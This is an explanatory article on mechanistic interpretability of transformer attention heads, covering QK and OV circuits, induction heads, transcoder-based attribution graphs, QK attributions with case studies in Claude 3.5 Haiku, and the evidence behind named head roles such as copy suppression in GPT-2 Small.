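# Attention circuits in transformers: what is still unknown about head roles, composition and large-scale mapping

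## How an attention head works and how circuits are traced

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It carries information from one place in a text to another, so that a name in the first sentence can affect the model's prediction in the fifth. An attention circuit is a group of heads that together produce a recognisable behaviour, along with their connections to each other and to the rest of the network. The field that tries to reverse-engineer these circuits is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers study a model's weights, which are fixed after training, and its activations, the numbers the model computes anew for each text.

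### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers added at that position. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token that might come next.

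A transformer alternates between two types of layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and processes each position separately. An attention layer consists of heads, which move information between positions. Nothing else in the network does this, so if a prediction depends on earlier words, a head must have carried information forward from them.

The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. This is hard to see in the usual presentation, which stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the heads' separate contributions gives exactly the same answer, which is why it makes sense to talk about the contribution of a single head.

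### One head, step by step

The query position, q, is the position for which the head computes an output, and a key position, k, is any position it draws on. In a model that generates text from left to right, k can only be q itself or an earlier position. x_q and x_k denote the residual stream at the two positions.

1. The head multiplies x_q by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and each x_k by a matrix W_K to get a key. Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. This length is the head dimension, d_head.

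2. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of d_head, is the attention score. The two matrices only ever act as a product, so one can merge them into W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and write

   score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k / √d_head

   (Elhage and colleagues leave the scaling factor out of their notation.)

3. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

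   A(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))

   These weights are the attention pattern. To "attend" to a position is to give it a large weight.

4. The head multiplies each x_k by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value, and averages the values using the weights from the pattern.

5. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this average back to the full width of the residual stream, where the head adds it at position q. With W_OV = W_O W_V, the output is

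   output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k

Suppose three positions get scores of 1, 4 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6 and 1, so their weights are about 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017. The middle position scores three points higher than the first, which makes its weight about twenty times larger. The head's output is therefore almost entirely W_OV applied to the middle position.

W_QK and W_OV are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but everything passes through a bottleneck of d_head numbers, so their rank (the number of independent directions on which they act) cannot exceed d_head. Many models also use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score also varies with the distance between the two tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that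 the scores are therefore affected by positional information that the residual stream does not contain. Strictly speaking, a head in such a model has a different W_QK for each distance.

### Why the two circuits come apart

Within a head, W_QK affects only the attention pattern, and W_OV affects only what the head moves once the pattern is set. Researchers therefore distinguish a QK circuit, which determines where a head attends, from an OV circuit, which determines what it copies and writes. The pattern mixes vectors across positions without changing their content, and W_OV applies the same transformation at every position. If two query positions give the same key position the same weight, they therefore receive the same thing from it.

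Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment on a model that has only attention layers. If we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This is because softmax was the only obstacle to linearity (they set normalisation layers aside). The same method of freezing attention patterns appears below in a much larger setting.

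The split between the QK and OV circuits can also cause errors in a model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a head can raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head links "in" to "mind" or "at" to "bay". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

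The two circuits can be analysed separately, but that does not mean training shapes them independently. In *Progress on Attention*, informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared units that jointly learn where information moves and what moves with baselines that learn only what moves. The joint units did somewhat better, and the team concluded that the two are probably coupled in real models, though it asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. A description of what a head does therefore probably needs both circuits.

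### Induction, the standard example

The best-known behaviour of an attention head is induction. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again: [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues turned this into a test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They feed a model a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and look for heads with two properties. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes these as prefix matching, where the head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it, and copying, where the head raises the probability of that next token. Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit. The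 tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head could get the same result by attending to any earlier word that plausibly fits next.

This definition is based on behaviour on an artificial input, and even there Olsson and colleagues found a continuum, with a clear group of heads well above chance. It doesn't specify how the head produces the behaviour (in small models, with help from a second head in an earlier layer) or what else the head does on normal text.

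### Features, and a substitute for the MLP layers

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness of the work. MLP layers were hard to analyze because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

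Progress came from changing the unit. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "the end of a plural noun subject". To find features, researchers train a small auxiliary network. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general recipe:

   z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is an activation vector from the model and z is a much longer list of feature activations, often at least 32 times as long. The function f outputs no negative values, and training pushes most entries of z to zero while keeping ĥ close to its target. If the target is h itself, the network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If h is the input of an MLP layer and the target is that layer's output, the network is a transcoder and can replace the MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer contributes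 to the reconstructed outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoder features. On a diverse set of prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, their largest version produced the same top token about half the time. Even this partial match is impressive for a model rebuilt from nameable parts. There is also some doubt about the features themselves. According to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features "are neurons in disguise".

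### Attribution graphs

To build an explanation from features, Ameisen and colleagues focus on one prompt and one predicted token. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and add back, at each layer and position, whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it does so by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work by the same steps.

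The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for the unreconstructed remainders. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

   edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s → t) adds up all the linear routes between the two, both straight along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of the frozen heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the feature's own threshold applies. This exact bookkeeping is what freezing buys. If the patterns could move, a change in one feature would alter scores, softmax would redistribute the weights, and no single number could stand for the influence of one feature on another.

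Raw graphs can have millions of edges even on short prompts. Pruning with the default settings removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes. A common measure of quality is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes as the fraction of influence from input tokens to the predicted token "that passes only through non-error nodes". Frozen heads produce no error nodes, so a graph can score well even when the attention in it is unexplained.

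The method works well when attention is not the hard part. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found "Texas" features on the route from "Dallas" to "Austin". They then set the Texas features to −4 times their value and "California" features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times theirs. The top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

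### What the frozen patterns leave out

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central. They also report many prompts where it was central, and call their graphs for those prompts "essentially useless". One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "Sally". The graph shows only a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". It doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad", because the attention patterns were frozen before the analysis began.

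The loss is clearer in a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and gives 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B, and the graph traces this answer to the token "B" in the list of options. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation affects the answer through where the heads attend.

Researchers usually check a graph by perturbing a feature in the real model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, so a feature that works by redirecting attention will look weak in both the graph and the test. They suspect this happens in a prompt where the model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they guess that it acts mainly on attention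 patterns.

The graph also doesn't show which head carried an edge. Each edge is a sum over all heads that could have moved the information, including chains of heads in successive layers. Kamath and colleagues observe that the number of these chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) illustrates the scale with a GPT-2 case study in which more than forty heads were involved under ordinary attention, compared with five after extra training made the attention patterns sparse.

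Freezing attention patterns remains common practice, and the graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) both depend on it. Freezing leaves unexplained why each head attends where it does, which Franco, Tassis and colleagues consider a crucial part of finding a circuit (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026). Kamath and colleagues made the first substantial progress on this problem in July 2025 with QK attributions, which split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

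### The questions that remain

Being able to explain one attention score on one prompt has sharpened other disagreements, including those about head roles. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) re-examines a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had described as measuring line width, and finds that it also connects the two halves of years such as 1776 and the fragments of long words. It is not obvious what the role of such a head would be, or how many prompts researchers would need to examine before naming it.

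The attention head may be the wrong unit of analysis, as the neuron was, but there is no replacement yet. Luger and colleagues say that they do not know how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for an MLP layer. In 2021 the situation was reversed, and MLP layers were the harder ones to analyze. Part of the difficulty is that a transcoder feature writes along one direction, whereas a head's score can depend on as many as d_head directions at once. Anthropic researchers also differ on how much evidence there is that models spread single attention computations over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues report significant evidence that they do, while Luger and colleagues, writing later, suspect the same but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

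Heads also feed into heads in later layers, and it is unclear how much of a model's behaviour depends on these combinations. Hanna and colleagues' open library traces circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but with attention frozen. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built graphs that also include nodes for attention. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can now generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which is about an eighth the size of the largest models the library handles.

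## What attribution explains about where a head attends

The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues rely on the attention score being bilinear before softmax, which means it is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and vice versa. If each vector is a sum of named parts, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part, just as (a + b)(c + d) multiplies out into four products.

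### Expanding the score

Sparse autoencoders supply the parts. Kamath and colleagues use one for the residual stream at each layer, so that the vector at the query position becomes

   x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_q

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is its activation, b is a bias vector that the SAE adds at every position, and e_q is the error, meaning whatever the features and the bias fail to reconstruct. The vector at the key position has the same form, with activations c_j and error e_k. Multiplying out gives

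   score(q, k) × √d_head = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + Σ_i a_i (f_iᵀ W_QK b) + Σ_j c_j (bᵀ W_QK f_j) + bᵀ W_QK b + E

The double sum covers pairs of features. The next two sums pair features on one side with the bias on the other, and E collects every product that contains e_q or e_k. The terms add up exactly to the score only because E includes everything the features don't capture.

The factor f_iᵀ W_QK f_j measures how well query feature i matches key feature j in this head. In the simplest architecture, it depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt and only the activations vary. But in models with rotary position embedding, the factor also varies with the distance between the tokens. Many models also normalise the residual stream before a head reads it, so the method has to approximate that step as a linear map and apply the map to the feature directions before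 computing the factor.

Suppose that two features are active on each side. The query features have activations of 2 and 1, and the key features have activations of 1.5 and 2. The first query feature matches the first key feature with a strength of 1.0, the second matches the second with 0.8, and both cross terms are 0.05 (all with the scaling by √d_head already included). Leaving out bias and error, the contributions are:

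| | Key feature 1 (1.5) | Key feature 2 (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (2) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Query feature 2 (1) | 0.075 | 1.6 | 1.675 |
| Total | 3.075 | 1.8 | 4.875 |

The score is 4.875, and the two matching pairs account for 4.6 of it. Each total gives a single feature's contribution across all its partners. If we delete key feature 1, the score falls by 3.075, to 1.8. Softmax exponentiates scores, so the position's weight relative to any other position falls by a factor of about 22. The effect on the attention pattern depends on the scores elsewhere in the text, which this table doesn't contain.

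Real tables are much larger. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs, which researchers sort by size and read from the top. Before QK attribution, Jermyn and colleagues had been working on QK diagonalization, which was meant to avoid the table. It trains new query and key features for a given head and counts only the interaction of query feature 1 with key feature 1, 2 with 2, and so on, so a score breaks down into a single list. Kamath and colleagues keep the table so that they can use the same features for every head.

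Earlier researchers had expanded a score this way for heads in indirect object identification, a task where a model has to work out which of two named people receives something. Other researchers had already found the important heads for that task by hand. But for an arbitrary prompt, someone first has to find the heads worth explaining.

### From a graph edge to a head

Kamath and colleagues find those heads by starting from the attribution graph. They take an edge that crosses from one position to another and calculate how much of it each head carries, which they call the head loading. They then look up the QK attributions at that pair of positions for the heads with the largest loadings.

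In a graph built from transcoders, the first of these calculations is impractical because there are too many routes between features. If two features are L layers apart in a model with H heads per layer, information can either stay on the residual stream or pass through one of the H heads at each layer, which gives (H + 1)^L routes. With 32 heads and ten layers, this is 33^10, or about 1.5 × 10^15. With frozen attention patterns, the sum over all the routes is easy to compute by a series of matrix multiplications, but dividing that sum among the routes is hard. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. A search algorithm might be able to pick out the few routes that matter, but Kamath and colleagues leave this to future work.

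Their solution is to place features at enough points along the way that no single edge can pass through two heads in succession. They call this "checkpointing". A chain of heads still appears in the graph, but as a chain of edges with a readable feature between each head and the next. They considered three ways to do it:

- Multi-token transcoders replace an attention layer with features that move between positions. Jermyn and colleagues' version reads a feature at the source position, moves it using a fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and writes it at the destination.
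- SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer add new nodes to a transcoder graph. Jermyn and colleagues had tried this and found it less helpful than they expected, because one could often guess the new nodes from the old graph.
- SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer replace the transcoders entirely, and each edge connects features in adjacent layers.

Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs because, with the other two options, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

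To see the attention layers, Kamath and colleagues gave up some of what transcoders had achieved for MLP layers, because attributions through them are no longer linear. Between transcoder features, influence is a fixed weight times an activation. With residual-stream SAEs, the model's real MLP layer sits between the two features, so the edge is computed from the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change. A neuron just below its threshold can have a gradient near zero even though a slightly larger input would switch it on. The edge is therefore accurate close to the original prompt but may be misleading further away. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions might be uninterpretable or specific to one prompt.

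Each edge is now the sum of a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP layer and a part that stays on the residual stream. If the source feature has direction v_s and activation a_s at position p_s, and the target has direction v_t and activation a_t at position p_t, the attention part is

   Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) A_h(p_t, p_s)

The sum is over the heads h in the source feature's layer, and each term is one head's loading. A loading is large only if the head attends from the target position to the source position and its OV circuit turns the source direction into something like the target direction. Suppose a_s is 2 and a_t is 3. A head with an OV match of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 2.7, while a second head with an OV match of 0.1 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.48. The second head attends almost as strongly as the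 first but carries only 15% of the attention part of the edge, so attention patterns alone are a poor guide to which heads matter.

Retraining a model can also reduce the number of heads needed to explain it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* computes attribution scores for heads in GPT-2 before and after training that makes attention sparse. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs accounted for 90% of the attribution on average, and the time to compute a graph fell from several hours to several minutes. These results describe the retrained model, though, and the original may have worked differently.

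### Aunt Sally

The main case studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Kamath and colleagues investigated why heads attend to "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt by tracing the edges into the "Sally" output and into "say Sally" features on the second "Aunt", where the prompt ends. They found that a small set of heads carried these edges.

In the QK attributions, these heads combine two heuristics. One matches any name, and the other matches names of aunts and uncles, using a "name of aunt/uncle" feature that is active on "Sally". This differs from the textbook account of induction, in which the head attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current word. The standard test on repeated random tokens couldn't reveal this difference, because nothing in a random sequence identifies a name as an aunt's or uncle's.

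To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads' QK circuits read them. This leaves the content that the heads copy unchanged, so any effect must come from where they attend. The test required intervening on many heads at once. When the researchers removed the features, the model still predicted a name, but it gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

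The first "Sally" gets its information about aunts from the first "Aunt". Most of the edges between them turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same group of heads carries nearly all of the strong ones. On the query side, these heads respond to "first name" features, and on the key side to "title preceding name" features, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Researchers usually call such heads "previous token" heads, but on this prompt the largest terms involve names and titles. The analysis leaves out position, which probably matters too. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and the feature pairs don't explain how it would. A variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that explaining attention by matching one query feature with one key feature is also too simple.

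Luger and colleagues later used QK attributions on a head that performs a looser form of induction in poetry. From the second token of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The leading query feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the leading key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would in literal induction. The head's flexibility therefore comes entirely from its QK circuit, which attention patterns alone would not have established.

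### The multiple-choice question

Haiku answers "B" to the question about the end of World War II. The researchers had guessed at a mechanism for this but could not confirm it with the old graph. Information about "B" moves to the token "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. Because of that feature, the final position attends to "1945" and copies the information about "B". Later heads then attend to the letter itself.

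The head loadings pointed to a fairly small group of heads. According to Luger and colleagues' summary, a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacts in these heads with the key-side "correct answer" feature. The "correct answer" feature also interacts with the query-side bias, which is present on every prompt. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the heads have a standing tendency to attend to correct answers, which a multiple-choice context strengthens. A list of feature pairs alone would not have shown this standing tendency.

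Kamath and colleagues then steered the "correct answer" feature on the key side by adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction. In one experiment, they suppressed it on the tokens for option B. In two others, they also added it to the tokens for option A or option C. Each option's tokens run from its content to the start of the next option's content, so they include the next option's letter. Kamath and colleagues report that these experiments validated the mechanism. The experiments show that the feature helps determine which option the heads select, but they provide less evidence about how the model knows that 1945 is correct.

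The "correct answer" features appear to come from features on "1945" that represent the year in the context of the end of the war, and from "end of World War 2" features in the question. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further. They explained how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not what determines which option it marks.

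Query-side features also matter for antonyms. Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", but when Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to produce synonyms of "small" such as "peu" and "faible".

### Concordance and discordance heads

Haiku answers "Yes" to the prompt "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. Surprisingly, Kamath and colleagues did not find clear evidence that it does this by recalling that bananas are yellow and comparing that with the colour in the question.

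Attribution traced "Yes" back to a "correct answer" feature, then to a feature for plausible properties of things. It traced "No" back to a feature for false statements about equalities, then to one for discordant statements. Both paths led back to the "banana" token, where the source features were mostly generic noun features, with some for bananas. These varied a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

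The heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carried the edge when the colour was yellow, while a different set, the discordance heads, carried it when the colour was red. An older kind of attribution graph would have shown similar inputs leading to opposite outputs without showing why.

QK attributions explain why these heads attend where they do. On the concordance heads, yellow features on the query side paired with banana features on the key side raise the attention score, while red features paired with banana features lower it. On the discordance heads, the signs are reversed. Whichever set attends to "banana" then writes a signal for concordance or discordance at the position of the colour word, and later layers convert that signal into "Yes" or "No". The heads therefore make the comparison while computing attention scores, and their OV circuits output the result.

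Kamath and colleagues tested this on the prompt with "yellow" by adding one red feature to the query-side input of both sets of heads and subtracting one yellow feature. The concordance heads attended less from the colour word to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate steering strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer, and scaling several heads together strengthened the effect.

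Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that more things have to be right for the model to answer "Yes". Several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of the statement, while one discordance head could be enough to produce a "No". They compare this to a person who can tell that 24 × 4 = 1023331 is false without multiplying, because 1023331 is far too large. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the same asymmetry could arise if discordance heads have larger effects on the output or if the model is biased towards "No" when its evidence is mixed. A better test would be to find what each concordance head checks and then write statements that fail only one of the checks.

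The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When Haiku judges whether 18+5=23, the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5" more strongly than they attend to "6" when it replaces the 5, and the discordance heads do the opposite. The query feature represents numbers separated by intervals of 5. Its interaction with "5" on the key side is positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, and with "6" the signs are reversed. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it. It seems to use its familiarity with sequences that go up in fives to check whether 5 fits. Kamath and colleagues report attention patterns and attributions for this prompt but no intervention, so the evidence is weaker than for the banana example.

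Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the features. The eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues gives a high score when the query and key vectors point in similar directions, and one with mostly negative eigenvalues does so when they point in opposite directions. This supports the general idea that these heads detect matches and mismatches. Kamath and colleagues also note that other researchers had used a different method to find "consistency heads" in open models.

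### What the attributions leave out

Attribution often leaves gaps like the missing explanation of why 1945 is correct. In an August 2025 review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind reported that error nodes are in many cases so prevalent that researchers can't trace the important circuits. In QK attribution, error appears on both the query side and the key side of every score. A large term that pairs a named feature with an error vector shows that the feature matched something, but doesn't identify what it matched. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for low-rank, interpretable components in the joint space of a head's queries and keys. These components don't have to be ones that an SAE has already learned.

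Whether a head attends to a position also depends on the scores at every other position, because softmax normalizes the scores together. The method can compute attributions for all of these positions, including negative ones, but someone has to search them by hand to find the inhibition that mattered. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar gap in attribution graphs as a whole, which explain why a model behaved as it did on a prompt but not why it didn't behave differently.

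The explanations also cover one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning records of a single run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Inferring the general rule from a few examples can fail, as Luger and colleagues found with the head in Haiku that connects the halves of years. The head does this because the tokenizer splits a year like 1776 into "1" and "776". On individual examples, QK attributions pair a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed this cutoff.

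Attributions for a single prompt don't predict what a head will do on other text, so more general rules may have to come from the weights. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) takes features from before and after an attention layer and writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of them at different positions. Each term becomes a readable rule: if feature a occurs earlier and feature b occurs now, a particular output feature becomes more or less likely. Such a rule makes predictions about text that nobody has examined yet, so one can test it.

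Researchers outside Anthropic have had less opportunity to check the case studies. Lindsey and colleagues noted in August 2025 that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on an open model. The public graphs of Qwen3-1.7B have since made some checks possible. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how these graphs list the leading feature pairs, and the leading features on each side, for their attention nodes. These nodes are learned replacements for the attention layers and have their own QK circuits, so the lists explain where the replacements attend but don't establish whether the original heads attend there for the same reasons.

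Kamath and colleagues leave several questions of method open, including how to add position to the explanation of induction, how to find important inhibition automatically, and how to identify the routes that matter in a transcoder graph without checkpointing. They also want to apply the method to entity binding (how a model keeps track of which property belongs to which person or thing), to tracking states that change, and to learning from examples in a prompt.

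The concordance heads may need the most further work. Kamath and colleagues found them checking a colour and a sum, but don't know what other kinds of property the heads can check, or exactly what information the OV circuits turn into a verdict. The name "concordance head" is provisional, because the researchers label each head by what it does on the prompt under study and generally don't expect it to play only that role on a wider range of text.

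## What it means for a head to have a role

Calling an attention head a concordance head can mean that it detects matches on the few prompts Kamath and colleagues studied, that it detects matches throughout ordinary text, or that the model cannot detect matches without it. Researchers use the word "role" for all three, although evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Attention patterns and QK attributions can show what a head does on one prompt. To find out what it does across ordinary text, researchers have to examine a large sample that wasn't selected for a particular task. They then check how much of the head's activity a label for its role covers, and how often the head is active in cases that fit the label. To find out whether the model needs the head, they usually ablate it, which means disabling it and measuring how much worse the model performs. They can replace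 the head's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average output over many texts (mean ablation), which is closer to what later layers normally receive.

### What ablation can show

Many heads are named on the assumption that if removing a head harms performance on a task, that task is the head's role. Yang, Cho and Inoue, in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, point out that removing a component (ablation) measures how much it matters but not how it acts. Removing a head that finds the right word to copy could lower accuracy as much as removing one that only helps the model recognise what kind of text it is reading.

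The inference also fails when a head does several things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They built one set of prompts that require copying a digit, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and another that require completing the random-looking string at the end of a link. They ablated each head in layer 10 and found that removing head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) reduced performance the most on both sets, so anyone who tested only the first set would have called it a digit-copying head.

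The measure of performance can mislead too. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from the text it is given. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from earlier text, so it relies more on in-context learning when its general knowledge is damaged. For example, if an ablation raises the loss (the penalty for poor predictions) by 0.5 at the 50th token and by 0.3 at the 500th, the model's in-context learning score rises by 0.2 even though its predictions are worse at both points.

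Ablating a head can have little effect even when the model normally uses it, because later components can make up for the missing head, which researchers call self-repair. The kind of ablation can also change which head looks important, as the title of the LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* suggests.

Good controls remove some of these doubts. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model from six different random starting points and tested whether it could retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one of the six models, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while ablating four other heads in the same layer made no difference. This is strong evidence that the model needs those four heads for this task, but they may also do other things. Xu also reports that every model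 tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters, needs a group of three to six induction heads. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, because they scored only 1% to 5% on the induction test before any ablation, so their scores could not fall much further.

### The catalogue of heads

Researchers have named many kinds of head besides induction heads. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and duplicate-token heads attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described in 2023, continue ordered sequences, for example by making "17" more likely after "16". Retrieval heads copy relevant information out of a long text. Kissane and colleagues went through every head in GPT-2 Small, recognised several known types and added a new one, the preposition mover.

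Most of these names describe heads on a task that the researchers chose, and the named heads may be only part of the mechanism behind that task. *Gaze Heads* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. It shows a model a comic strip with six panels, asks about each panel in turn, and scores every head by how much it attends to that panel. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compares the published list of gaze heads with its own sets of heads for the different steps of a task. Of its 32 heads for reading a panel, 23 are among the top 100 gaze heads. Of its 50 heads for the other steps, such as linking items together or choosing the output language, only seven are. The gaze score missed most of the heads for these other steps because they don't attend to the part of the image that the model is describing.

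### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of a single head, head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found similar heads on narrow tasks, where they seemed to work against the right answer, and had called them "negative name movers" or "anti-induction heads". McDougall and colleagues argue that both names describe the same general behaviour. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

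In a sample from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the most effect, 80% met the paper's definition of copy suppression. The head's weights fit this account. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. For about 96%, a query that represents a prediction of the token matches that token's own key better than any other token's key.

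To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical:

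   effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect on the output is removed. If D_removed were 0.100 and D_kept were 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9% on a large collection of web text, and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions on which the head matters most.

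This is evidence about ordinary text, which most of the catalogue lacks. But the 76.9% figure doesn't measure how well anyone could predict the head's attention weights, because the test keeps the real weights on the tokens that pass the filter. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely when or how strongly copy suppression happens. They also note that the head makes the model less overconfident but may have formed for a different reason, such as undoing naive copying by earlier layers.

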